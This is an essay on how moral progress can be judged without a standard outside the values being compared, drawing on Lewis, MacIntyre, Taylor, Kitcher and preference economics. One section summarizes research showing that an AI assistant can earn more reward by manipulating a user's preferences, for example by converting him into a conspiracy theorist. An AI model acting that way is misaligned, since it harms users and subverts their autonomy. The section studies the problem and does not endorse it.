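C. S. Lewis thought that nobody could compare two moralities without a standard outside both. In *The Poison of Subjectivism* (1943), he argued that if "good" means only what a people's ideology happens to favor, then no ideology can be better than another, and "progress" and "decadence" are equally meaningless. A moral standard, like a measuring rod, had to be independent of the things it measured. Lewis had a point against his targets, who treated all values as local products yet hoped to improve them. But measuring moral progress requires both an independent standard and the ability to tell how things measure up to it, and most theories about the nature of morality deal only with the standard.

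Moral realists believe, as Lewis did, that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. They can therefore define progress exactly, as values getting closer to the truth, and undetected corruption as a society moving away from the truth while approving of the change. These definitions make the standpoint problem easier to state but don't help solve it. Buchanan and Powell point out in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that realism would protect us from error only if people could now discern all the moral facts, which is hard to believe after so many earlier mistakes. They think that philosophers who define valid norms as the outcome of ideal reasoning are no better off, because nobody reasons in ideal conditions. Michael Huemer tries to do more in his defense of realism, by arguing from liberal trends that many societies share.

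Moral relativists hold that moral norms are valid only within some context, such as a community. In its crudest form, relativism implies that the acceptance of homosexuality is progress in Sweden but would not be in Nigeria. But cultures have no sharp boundaries, and the APA post asks why the majority's opinion should settle the matter for gay Nigerians, who face long prison sentences and mob violence. This kind of relativism also removes the standpoint problem in the wrong way, by making completely successful corruption impossible by definition. If a community's present norms are the standard, any change it has fully accepted counts as progress there.

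J. David Velleman, a relativist, tried to keep a standard of progress by appealing to intelligibility. Roughly, people need to make sense to themselves and to one another, and some ways of life serve this need better than others. Sodoma (2019) builds on his argument in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, where a typical improvement is a community closing a gap in its shared concepts. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, a secretary whose boss kept touching her might have found it hard to explain what was wrong, even to herself. A community cannot become more intelligible just by approving of its own norms, but the standard may still be too easy to satisfy. A rigid caste society might meet it, since everyone there may know exactly what to expect of everyone else. Velleman also saw that using intelligibility as a measure for every community raises the question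 of whether the theory is still relativist.

The skeptic's challenge may seem hardest for expressivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe facts. For them, "that was progress" expresses approval, which is what the skeptic discounts. But an expressivist may also disapprove of attitudes that depend on ignorance or flattery, including her own. Simon Blackburn used this idea to explain how she can admit that she might be wrong. She can accept that some of her attitudes might not survive an improvement in her outlook. In 2007 Andy Egan objected that she judges improvements by her own standards. If an attitude is so entrenched that nothing she would regard as an improvement could dislodge it, she can't make sense of its being mistaken, although she can easily think this about her neighbor's entrenched attitudes. Thorough corruption would leave people with attitudes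 entrenched in this way.

Lumer (2025), in *Moral progress*, tries to base the measure of moral progress on something other than morality. He argues that if we use a moral standard to choose among moral standards, we start from an arbitrary point, and only people who already share it will accept the result. So he begins with prudence, or what is good for each individual, and asks which shared moral standard would serve everybody's interests, for instance by settling conflicts. He arrives at a standard of well-being that gives priority to the worse off. This standard depends less on our existing moral views when we judge changes that affect hunger or disease. But views about people's interests change too. If a villager in 1450 thought that her greatest interest was the salvation of her soul, using a measure that leaves salvation out assumes from the start that she was wrong.

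### Provisional judgments, circularity and smugness

Buchanan and Powell think that we can make sensible judgments of progress without a complete theory of morality. They say these judgments should use several criteria, because there may be several basic moral principles and because there are different sorts of improvement. Acting from better motives, for example, is different from complying better with valid norms. The judgments should also be provisional, because people have often been wrong about morality and psychologists have found many biases in people today. Buchanan and Powell also see a moral reason for modesty, since people have committed many crimes in the name of progress.

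For similar reasons, Buchanan and Powell follow the philosopher Gerald Gaus in refusing to measure progress by how close a society has come to an ideal. If the ideal resembles our own society, we may understand it well, but the injustices we live with may have shaped it. If it is remote, such as a world of universal love, we can't know whether people could live in it or would be better off there. Judging small improvements is usually safer, although this may leave the deepest injustices alone. Buchanan and Powell think the risk is smaller where disadvantaged people have a say and society tolerates bold experiments in living.

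Judging a change by several criteria helps only if the change did not produce them all. Five clocks that agree are good evidence of the time, but much weaker evidence if someone set them all by the same watch. Similarly, if a commercial society teaches its members to prize choice, privacy, efficiency and ambition, a change that does well on all four has passed something closer to one test than four.

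Buchanan and Powell also say that judgments of progress deserve more trust when the people making them have good factual information, hear from people who disagree, know how norms have changed before, and guard against predictable biases, including those that come from inequality. They describe a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. The woman is plainly a loving grandmother, but she also mentions in passing that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, which she thinks sets a fine example. Tocqueville believed that such callousness depended on extreme inequality.

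This advice runs into the standpoint problem again when Buchanan and Powell apply it to human rights. They argue that people can best judge whether the spread of human rights is progress in places where those rights already exist to a sufficient degree. A monk could similarly say that only the devout can judge devotion. But part of Buchanan and Powell's claim is factual. Where a society bars women from all but the simplest schooling, women have few chances to show what they can do, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they are incapable of more. If the society opens its universities and women do well there, the prediction that they would fail was wrong, and people who believed it can see this without first becoming egalitarians. The monk would need comparable evidence that people who aren't devout could recognize.

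Sauer admits that the present would look worse by past standards, but he answers the charge of circularity by saying that modern values grew gradually out of older ones. He says the choice between past and present standards would be arbitrary if values had changed abruptly, as if a society of chess players had woken up one morning as poker players and declared chess the inferior game. He thinks moral change is more like the history of biology. Modern biology and the Bible each look unjustified from the other's point of view, but biology developed within a religious culture whose outlook turned out to be unsustainable by that culture's own standards.

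The biology example works because believers and biologists shared a standard. Both wanted an account of living things that fitted what people observed. To defend a change in values the same way, Sauer has to find a shared standard and show that the old outlook failed to meet it, which is close to what Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor ask for. He also remarks that the people who want to go back to chess are now in the minority, but this hardly matters, since they would also be in the minority after a successful corruption.

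Sauer also faces the less serious charge of smugness, because his theory implies both that we are better than our ancestors and that history was tending in our direction. But calling votes for women an improvement doesn't imply that relations between men and women are now fine, as the APA post points out, and Sauer expects setbacks as well as gains. A smug view can also still be correct. The same charge would apply to a critic of modern life who thinks she has seen through a corruption that fooled everyone else.

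### Which standards did the change leave alone?

A standard can come from the same society as the change it judges, and even from the same century, provided that the change did little to shape it. Similarly, a carpenter can measure a wooden table with a wooden ruler, as long as the ruler keeps its length when the table swells. So independence can be partial, although Lewis's demand makes it sound all or nothing.

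Lending at interest is one of the things that shocked the villager of 1450. A banker who calls its acceptance progress because there is nothing wrong with interest is relying on the value that changed. His argument is slightly better if he says that adults should be free to make their own bargains, though a commercial society probably taught him that as well. It is much better if he starts from the principle that lenders should not ruin poor families. The villager would have agreed with that principle, and medieval critics of usury often appealed to it. The banker can't know in advance whether the change meets this standard, because loans have helped poor families survive bad harvests but have also caused many of them to lose their land. Someone has to find out which happened more, and where.

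Historians can often tell whether a standard was shaped by a particular change. They can look for people who voiced the standard beforehand, opponents of the change who appealed to it, and people who held it in places the change never reached. They also have to check how people applied it, because a society may keep a word such as "honor" or "fairness" while gradually changing what it means. A critic who says that banking corrupted us by destroying solidarity should likewise be able to show that people valued solidarity, in her sense of the word, before the banks arrived.

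A standard can be independent of a change in values and still be a bad test of it. A coin toss is independent of any such change but useless for judging it. The belief that some people are slaves by nature is far older than printing, but it would be a terrible standard for judging printing's effects. Before relying on an old standard, we need some reason to accept it, preferably one that people on both sides of the change could recognize.

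## Judging a change by the old values and the new

A judge can use everything both sides of a change care about, rather than look for a single standard they share, such as the rule that lenders should not ruin poor families. She compares the society before and after the change, first by the old values and then by the new, and trusts the result only where the two comparisons agree. If the later society is better even by the old values, it has more in its favor than the approval of people who grew up in it. A complaint about decline is more than nostalgia if people with the new values would also have to count the later society as worse.

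Suppose a society cares about only two goods, loyalty and freedom, and that we can measure each from 0 to 10. At first its members give loyalty a weight of 0.7 and freedom a weight of 0.3. Their grandchildren do the reverse. The society starts at 8 for loyalty and 3 for freedom, so it scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 by the old weights and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 by the new ones. It might then develop in any of these ways:

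| Later loyalty and freedom | Score by old weights (6.5 at the start) | Score by new weights (4.5 at the start) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 | No agreement |
| 7 and 9 | 7.6 | 8.4 | Gain by both |
| 5 and 4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | Loss by both |

If the society moves to (4, 9), each generation prefers the society it knows, so the method can't settle which is better. A move to (7, 9) is a gain even by the grandparents' values, because they lose one point of loyalty and gain six of freedom. A move to (5, 4) gives the grandchildren a little more of the freedom they prize most, but even they must admit that the loss of loyalty outweighs it.

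When the two generations agree, anyone whose weights lie between theirs will agree too, because that person's gain is a weighted average of the two generations' gains. Someone with more extreme weights may disagree. A clan elder who gives loyalty 0.9 and freedom 0.1 would see the move to (7, 9) as a fall from 7.5 to 7.2. The two generations may also agree because both have left something out. If neither cares how the society treats foreigners, they can agree that life has improved while foreigners are worse off than ever.

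The method also scores whole societies, not the change in values we want to judge. Suppose growing wealth would have raised freedom to 9 anyway, and the new values' only effect was to lower loyalty by a point. With its old values the society would have reached (8, 9), which scores 8.3 by the old weights and 8.7 by the new. Both scores are higher than those for (7, 9), so by both generations' standards the period as a whole was a gain but the change in values was a loss. The opposite can happen if a famine leaves a society worse off but new values of mutual help limit the harm. To credit or blame the new values, a historian has to estimate what would have happened without them.

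### Old baskets and new baskets

Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation. Suppose the price of coal rises by half and the price of telephone calls falls by half. The grandparents spent 70 percent of their budget on coal and 30 percent on calls, so their basket now costs 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2 times as much. Their grandchildren's basket would have been 30 percent coal and 70 percent calls at the old prices, and it now costs 0.8 times as much. So prices have risen by 20 percent with base-year weights and fallen by 20 percent with current-year weights. Both figures are correct. If every price had risen by 10 percent, both baskets would cost 10 percent more.

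The economist Irving Fisher recommended taking the geometric mean of the two indices, which here gives a fall of about 2 percent. A judge of moral change could likewise average the old and new weights, so that loyalty and freedom count equally. The disputed move from (8, 3) to (4, 9) then becomes a gain, from 5.5 to 6.5. But nobody in the example held those weights, and if one generation's values are sound and the other's corrupt, averaging gives the corrupt values half the weight.

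Price indices also rely on an assumption we can't make here, that tastes stay the same. Economists usually suppose that a household burns less coal because coal has become more expensive, not because its tastes have changed. On that assumption, if the household could still afford its old basket but buys a different one, it must be better off by its own standards. If its tastes have changed, the same purchase shows only that its new tastes favor the new basket.

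It can be hard to say whether tastes have changed at all. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that this is partly a matter of definition, since an observer can attribute a change in behavior either to new preferences or to new circumstances. Perhaps the grandparents prized loyalty because a family without loyal neighbors starved in a bad winter, and their grandchildren have insurance. A historian could say that loyalty lost weight, or that people still cared about security and found another way to get it. The two generations agree much more under the second description. A defender of progress can therefore find universal agreement by describing values broadly ("a good life"), while a critic can make that agreement disappear by describing them narrowly ("keeping the Sabbath"). To choose fairly between the descriptions, the historian needs evidence about the trade-offs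 people made, such as whether the families who got rich first kept helping their neighbors.

### How much the two sides agree on

The villager of 1450 and the resident of the modern city agree most easily about wide progress, such as better health and fewer child deaths. But counting the goods they agree about would be misleading, because the villager may give one good far more weight than the rest. If the villager gives the salvation of souls a weight of 0.9 and everything else together a weight of 0.1, a one-point fall in salvation outweighs an eight-point rise in everything else.

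Klenk and Sauer (2021), in *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress*, set aside any criterion on which a change is progress if some person or group prefers the result. They argue that because preferences vary, the same change would both be progress and not be progress, depending on who judges it. Requiring both sides to agree avoids the contradiction but often gives no verdict. With the weights in the example, the two generations would disagree on roughly a quarter of all changes if changes came in random directions. If each generation's verdict were an independent coin toss, two generations would agree on half of all changes, and ten generations would all agree on about one in 500.

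In practice, judging a change by the old values and by the new probably gives different verdicts more often than it would for random changes. People who come to prize freedom repeal the laws that bind them to their families and guilds, and so trade loyalty for freedom, which their grandparents would have refused to do. The changes in values that people most want to judge are therefore the ones on which the old and new standards conflict.

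The result also depends on whose old values the judge counts. Many slaveholders thought abolition a disaster. If their values are the old standard, the method doesn't settle whether abolition was progress, although Jamieson thought any plausible measure of moral progress must count it as progress. But enslaved people belonged to the same society, and abolition was a gain by the values they already held. No earlier society had a single way of weighing values, and a historian who writes that "the old values" opposed a change has often relied on the people who could publish.

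### Improvement one step at a time

The economist John Harsanyi addressed changing preferences in *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). He was also working then on how to compare different people's satisfaction, and according to *The Homeless Observer* (2010), his approach at first centered on empathetic understanding. To compare a woman's life before and after her tastes changed, an observer has to imagine living each life with the tastes that go with it, much as he would to compare two different women. This is hard for someone who has only ever had one of the two sets of tastes.

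The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, doubts that anyone can compare two states directly when people in each prefer their own. He proposes comparing them through the steps that lead from one to the other. He calls a series of steps an improvement path if no step is for the worse and at least one is for the better, judged by the tastes people have when they take each step. Their tastes may change along the way.

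This can lead people to an outcome that their original tastes would have ruled out. Suppose the society moves from (8, 3) to (7, 5.5). By the old weights, its score rises slightly, from 6.5 to 6.55. People get used to the new arrangements and come to weight the two goods equally, so their society now scores 6.25. They then move to (4, 9), which they score at 6.5, and in time adopt the grandchildren's weights. Each generation approved of the step it took, but the first generation would have scored (4, 9) at 5.5 and rejected it.

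Such steps are useful as a measure only if they never form a circle. A man who longs for the sea when he lives in the mountains, and for the mountains when he lives by the sea, could move every few years, feel better off each time and end up in his first house. Von Weizsäcker excludes this with the hypothesis that tastes are adaptive, which means roughly that people value the state they live in, compared with any alternative, at least as highly as they would if they were used to the alternative. In 2005 he assumed directly that improvement paths never lead back to their start. With some further assumptions, for instance that tastes are continuous and that people always want more, he proved that a function V then ranks all the states, with V(y) greater than V(x) exactly when people whose tastes have adapted to x can reach y by an improvement path. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*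 (2013) he derived the absence of circles from adaptive tastes, assuming also that tastes are continuous, that people always want more and that a regularity condition holds. He concluded that economists can still measure welfare if and only if tastes are adaptive.

The theorem shows that talk of improvement can be coherent even when tastes change. But it ranks baskets of consumer goods, and to give the ranking moral weight, von Weizsäcker adds the axiom that a person would rather follow an improvement path than stay where she is, even knowing that her tastes will change on the way. This is very plausible for furniture and food but much less so for values. The villager of 1450 would not have set out on a path that ended with none of her descendants believing in God, even if she had been told that they would welcome every step. The salesman who became content to mislead elderly customers may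 also have approved of each small step.

Some people want their own preferences to change. A smoker may wish she had no taste for cigarettes, and if she loses it, she approves of the change both before and after. A slave owner troubled by his conscience might likewise have wished he cared less about money. When people hoped to become what a change later made them, their wish is evidence that the old values contained a reason for the change. But their upbringing shaped these wishes too. A novice who prays to be cured of her doubts also wants her mind changed, and her religious training may be the source of that wish.

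### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the phrase "sour grapes" for people's tendency to think less of what they cannot have, and von Weizsäcker says his notion of adaptive preferences is closely related. So the adaptive preferences that allow von Weizsäcker to rank states consistently also give people a reason to distrust later contentment.

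A ruler could take over a society like the grandchildren's, at (4, 9), and use censors and youth leagues to move it to (7, 3). By its members' original weights, its score would fall from 7.5 to 4.2. A generation later, people who have never known freedom might give it a weight of only 0.3. They would score the old society at 5.5 and their own at 5.8, and they would be sincerely glad that the ruler came.

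As long as the old values count, a ruler cannot make a change qualify as progress by manufacturing approval for it. But he can always keep it from being judged corruption, because that judgment would require his contented subjects to agree. Requiring agreement therefore makes the most thorough corruption the hardest to identify. It also creates a problem for reformers. When a privileged caste has taught everyone that its privileges are just, any reform that abolishes them will be a loss by the old values, so it cannot be judged progress.

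The old values may also be sour grapes. In 1450 some women presumably thought that learning did not suit them, perhaps partly because no university would admit them. If a judge discounts the approval of the ruler's subjects because they had no alternative, she must discount these women's acceptance of their lot for the same reason. She cannot tell from the scores when to do this, because they measure only how much people value each thing, not how they came to value it.

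### When an assistant can change what people want

Computer scientists face the same choice of standards when they design a system that serves a person and can also influence her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step the person has a state of mind θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This determines a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does. Each action can change both the world and θ. Usually no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, so the designers have to decide which reward functions count.

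In one of their examples a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this as he is now, and scores the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur has a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. So if it plans three or more steps ahead, it does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose:

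| Objective | Preferences that determine the score | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | The system can gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end, applied to everything that happened | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation is even more rewarding |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | The system may hold her to them after she has good reason to change, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
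| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would probably have had at each moment without the system | She gets no help in improving on that course, and harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, provided they develop just as they would have without the system | Doing nothing is often the only thing allowed |
| Myopic reward | Her present preferences, one step ahead | Some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays at once, and the system is less capable |
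| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable by all of them |

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can lead a person into a life he comes to hate. This problem is the least obvious, because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him. Once he is a poet, he detests it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the young Derek would have wanted it to.

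Most of these objectives have a counterpart in arguments about moral progress. People who judge all of history by present values use final reward, which makes retrospective endorsement the goal. A traditionalist who judges the modern city by the standards of 1450 uses initial reward. Jamieson's list of undisputed improvements is a kind of privileged reward.

ParetoUD is the closest to the two-standard method. It requires the system's course of action to have an expected score at least as high as doing nothing, judged by each reachable state of mind θ. Among the courses that meet this requirement, it selects one that can't be improved by one standard without becoming worse by another. It is stricter than a comparison of old and new values because it also counts preferences the person could have come to hold but never did. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. For whole societies the requirement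 would be stricter still, because propaganda could probably instill almost any values, including a fanatic's. To reach any verdict, a judge would have to exclude some standards as unworthy of consideration, and she would need a reason for doing so.

ParetoUD also compares the system's effects with what would have happened without it, which is the right comparison for assigning credit or blame. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is difficult to define even for software. The comparison is harder still for a historical change such as printing, because we can't observe how the sixteenth century would have gone without it.

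Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same numbers can reverse people's intuitions about Bob. A boy who loathes piano lessons at first but loves them once he can play would, like Bob, object beforehand and approve afterwards, yet many parents would feel entitled to insist on the lessons. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish the lessons from the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count. That hope applies only partly to history, since a piano teacher can see how the boy is getting on and stop, while nobody was in charge of the spread of printing.

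### Asking the people of 1930

The old values are also hard to apply in practice to a later society, because the people who held them never saw it. Suppose someone could bring the villager to the modern city and ask for her verdict. If he showed her the children's hospital first and the empty churches last, she might answer differently than if he had begun with the churches. If he told her very little, she would judge in ignorance. If he let her live there for twenty years so that she understood everything, she might well approve, but by then she might have adopted the city's values. He has to choose what to tell her, and his own values will guide the choice.

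*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether contact with Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1930, would change how people today see the past. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Asking a modern model to play someone from 1930 works less well because it tends to reveal knowledge of later events.

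The study had 240 participants in the United States and Britain, of whom 121 were randomly assigned to Talkie and 119 to a modern model, GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model and then tried to predict its moral judgments on four questions. One was whether it was good or bad for a married woman to take a paying job when her husband could already support the household. They also had to predict the model's reason, and could try up to three times with feedback. Before and after the session, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people today, twenty years ago and a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They answered a separate question about how well people lived up to their own values. Separating the two improves on earlier surveys about moral decline, in which a low rating could mean either bad values or bad conduct.

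At first, both groups thought people had cared more about these virtues a hundred years ago than they do today. In the Talkie group, the average rating for people of that time fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating for people today hardly moved. The gap, today's rating minus the past rating, went from −0.80 to +0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. In the modern-model group, the gap only went from −0.61 to −0.54. The difference between the two changes was 0.79 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Ratings of how well people lived up to their values shifted in the same direction, but somewhat less.

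The participants may not have ended up closer to the truth. The surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert used to argue that kindness has not declined began in 1965, so they do not show how kind people were in 1930. Participants often asked Talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and most of them would find its answers on those topics harsh. Yakura and colleagues suggest that this may have lowered their ratings of people's kindness and honesty in general. The participants showed little sign of reconsidering their own values. They judged the old values by the new ones and thought less of the past as a result. This is only half of the two-standard method, and the other half would be to ask the people of 1930 to judge us by their values.

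We cannot simply treat Talkie's answers as those of people in 1930. Many people then never wrote for publication, and archives preserved some kinds of writing much more carefully than others. The model's training text includes plenty by judges and newspaper editors but little by farmhands or domestic servants. It also reflects what people were willing to print, which may differ from what they said at home. Scanning errors and training choices add further distortions. Yakura and colleagues therefore describe such a model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, rather than a sample of what people in 1930 believed.

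The choice of questions also matters. The researchers selected 12 from about 420 candidates in old opinion surveys, looking for moral questions that would make sense in both periods. They sampled each model's answers to a question many times and then chose one reference answer, favoring the position the model took most often. This is sensible for a guessing game, but it can make a divided period look unanimous. If 55 percent of a model's answers condemned working wives and the rest defended them, participants would have seen only the condemnation. Yakura and colleagues warn that such choices can create the contrast that a study then reports.

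The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the date, because the two models differed in size, style and ability, and participants knew when they were talking to a historical one. Talkie's makers have also released a model of the same design trained on modern web text, which would make a fairer control. The researchers measured the effect minutes after a single session, so nobody knows whether it lasts.

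Researchers can check some of Talkie's answers against the opinion polls that began in the mid-1930s, and a model that did well on these would be a better guide to the old standard than a historian's guess. But using the model to judge the present would still require giving it information about the present. A short description in a prompt leaves out almost everything, and its writer chooses what to include. Further training on later text would supply far more information, but that text is full of later values. Yakura and colleagues propose an experiment that would show how much this matters. They would train the 1930 model onward to 1950 in two versions, one on a record that includes the Second World War and one on a record with the war removed, and let people question both.

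## Judging values by the problems they solve and the societies they sustain

A judge who evaluates a change by the old values and then by the new often reaches conflicting verdicts. Some philosophers think she should look at how people got from one outlook to the other. If the old outlook was failing in ways its own followers could see, and the new one fixed those failures, she can call the change an improvement without finding a standard independent of both.

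### When an outlook fails by its own standards

Alasdair MacIntyre defended this kind of comparison in his 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*. He began with everyday cases, such as a man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly and is then suddenly fired. The man can no longer trust the signs he used to rely on, such as friendly greetings and good appraisals. MacIntyre called this an epistemological crisis. Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, quotes his account of how such a crisis ends. The person finds a new story that explains both how he could reasonably have held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly. The fired man might learn, for example, that the firm had been praising everybody for months to keep them calm before a sale.

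MacIntyre argues that a rival tradition of thought has a stronger case than an older one when it can solve problems that the older tradition's followers recognize but cannot solve, and can also explain why their way of thinking left them stuck.

MacIntyre used Ireland around 1700 to show how far apart two communities can be. English settlers used the name Londonderry for the place the Irish called Doire Colmcille, St. Columba's oak grove. The settlers thought unowned land could become someone's private property, but the Irish thought some land never could, so they saw taking such land as theft. Even someone who understood both communities would have had no neutral position from which to judge them. MacIntyre doubted that modern people are better placed. He thought modern languages are flexible enough to describe both views, but their speakers no longer share enough background to settle major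 disputes.

Charles Taylor developed the idea further in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, taking the physics of motion as his model. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a stone keeps flying after it leaves the hand. Philosophers in Padua looked in vain for something that kept pushing it. Galileo and his successors decided that continued motion needs no explanation, which solved the problem and showed why the Paduans had failed. Nobody could justify a move from Galileo back to Aristotle equally well. Taylor claims only that the later view is less false than the earlier one, and a third view may one day replace it.

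Taylor also describes a case in which the losing side had not noticed any failure. The older science aimed to understand humanity's place in a meaningful order, and its followers cared little about controlling nature. He thinks a debate with the new science would have been a draw before either side had results. But the older science implied that tinkerers would never achieve much, so its defenders could not explain why the new science worked so well.

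Taylor's best moral example is punishment. In the middle of the eighteenth century, a crowd could watch an executioner slowly torture a parricide to death. Taylor thinks the spectators cared about pain but believed that a horrible crime had upset an order uniting society and the cosmos, and that only a horrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in this order, partly because of the new science, torture lost its main justification and the old reluctance to cause pain remained. Someone who prefers modern punishments can therefore point to a mistake about how the world works, rather than rely only on modern squeamishness. Taylor admits that the change in punishment also had other causes, some of them perhaps sinister.

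Correcting a false belief can also remove a good restraint. Suppose a merchant feeds the poor of his parish every winter because he expects it to shorten his time in purgatory. His grandson stops believing in purgatory and keeps the money, and the poor go hungry. If purgatory doesn't exist, the grandson has corrected an error about the cosmos, much as the opponents of torture did, but his values are worse than his grandfather's. Taylor's argument succeeds for punishment because the attitude left over, a dislike of suffering, deserved to survive, and we can't learn that from physics.

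### Clearing up a confusion

Taylor argues that we can sometimes recognize a change of view as an improvement by the kind of change it is. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that people can't resent someone they love. Once he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is sure that he loves her. He doesn't need to compare the two views against an outside standard to trust the new one, because he knows he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

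Taylor's moral example is a teenager called Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings. Pete feels his family is cheating him, because he half-consciously believes that the eldest child deserves more. When he notices this belief, he rejects it and treats his family better. Taylor thinks most practical reasoning between people works this way. We show someone a contradiction, or a fact he has been avoiding, and hope he can't deny it.

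Michele Moody-Adams applies a similar idea to the concepts used in moral judgments. According to *Moral Progress: an Introduction* (Musschenga and Meynen, 2017), she holds that moral beliefs improve when people grasp more of the richness and range of a concept they already have, and that practices improve when people act on that understanding. For example, a schoolmaster who has always condemned cruelty may think only of beatings, and later realize that he is also being cruel when he mocks a stammering boy in front of the class. He has not adopted a new value, and he might well have agreed years earlier if someone had described the boy's misery to him.

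This makes the standard partly independent of the change, because people held it beforehand. But people can stretch an old concept in a bad direction. The citizens who learned to report their neighbors' private remarks to the police could say they had finally understood how much loyalty requires. Musschenga and Meynen think Moody-Adams's criterion could become usable if someone worked out in more detail what the depth of a concept is. Until then, anyone judging a change has to decide case by case whether people have understood a concept better or stretched it.

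### A convert tells his story

Imagine a student called Martin who has always believed that every human being matters equally. He feels like a hypocrite because he loves his brother far more than any stranger. Then he joins a nationalist movement, whose members tell him that his feelings were right and his principle was wrong. He now believes that morality is loyalty to one's own people and that the suffering of foreigners is no concern of his. He no longer feels guilty, and he can even explain his former error by saying that newspaper owners promoted universal kindness because they wanted cheap foreign labor.

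Martin is sincere, and his story seems to meet all of MacIntyre's and Taylor's criteria. His old outlook had problems by its own standards, and the new one solved them and explained how they arose. He has cleared up a confusion and would say he understands loyalty more deeply.

Martin's story fails when we look closely at his confusion. Like Joe, he wrongly assumed that two things were incompatible. He thought that if all people matter equally, he ought to feel equal affection for all of them. Giving up that assumption would have relieved his guilt without giving him a reason to ignore foreigners. He used the correction of a small mistake to justify a much larger change. When a society's reformers or reactionaries say they abandoned an old value because it had failed, historians can likewise ask whether the failure called for abandoning it or only for a modest repair.

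Other parts of his story can be checked too. His friends may remember that he never worried about hypocrisy until the recruiters brought it up, which would mean the movement caused the crisis it then resolved. Someone can find out who owned the newspapers and what they printed about foreign labor. People who left the movement may tell a story as good as his, in which they joined because they were lonely and later noticed they had stopped asking whether its claims were true. Taylor's argument requires the story to work in only one direction, so equally good stories about joining and leaving would leave the matter open.

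Pete's case deserves the same scrutiny. He eventually accepted the description of his feelings that his parents had given to a social worker. It may have been accurate. But if Pete had been doing most of the housework, his parents may have talked him out of a real grievance, and he would later remember this as growing up. To tell which happened, we would have to know how the family had treated him.

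Not every conversion is suspect. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) presents MacIntyre's view that a person who moves from one tradition to another may be moving toward greater intelligibility, if the second can resolve a crisis that the first could not. A bad story behind a conversion also doesn't prove that the conversion was bad, since a slave trader might give up the trade because of a dream.

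MacIntyre himself warned against the kind of certainty Martin has. He contrasted Hamlet with the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, who discovers that she has completely misread her friend Harriet's position, adopts Mr. Knightley's reading, and has no further doubts. MacIntyre thought philosophers had usually been too much like Emma. People who have been through one such crisis should realize they may face another, and can claim at most to have the best account anyone has given so far.

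### What Kitcher thinks ethics is for

The philosopher Philip Kitcher compares values by how well they serve their function. In the theory he published in 2011, which Musschenga and Meynen summarize, our ancestors could live together in small groups because they had some capacity for altruism, but it was limited and fragile. Some people exploited those who cooperated, and quarrels threatened to break up the group. Kitcher calls such breakdowns altruism failures. People reduced these failures by learning to follow commands and rules, which made them behave as altruists would even when they didn't feel like it. Groups tried out different rules, and Kitcher thinks ethics began as this way of remedying altruism failures.

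Successful cooperation gave people new desires, which created new conflicts, including some within a single person. Ethics therefore acquired secondary functions, such as guiding the development of character. A change in values is progress if the new code performs these functions better than the old one. Kitcher thinks he can make this comparison without moral truths, just as a cook can tell that sharpening has improved her knife without a theory of the perfect knife.

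The test is easier to apply to a single change than to a whole age. If two families fight over a well every summer until the village adopts a rule for taking turns, the rule has fixed a definite problem, and anyone can compare the summers before and after. Comparing the whole morality of 1450 with that of a modern city is much harder. One may do better at looking after elderly relatives, and the other at protecting religious minorities. When a code performs several functions, a gain in one can come with a loss in another, and Kitcher's account of how ethics began includes no method for weighing them. He is therefore much more willing to call particular changes progressive than to rank entire codes.

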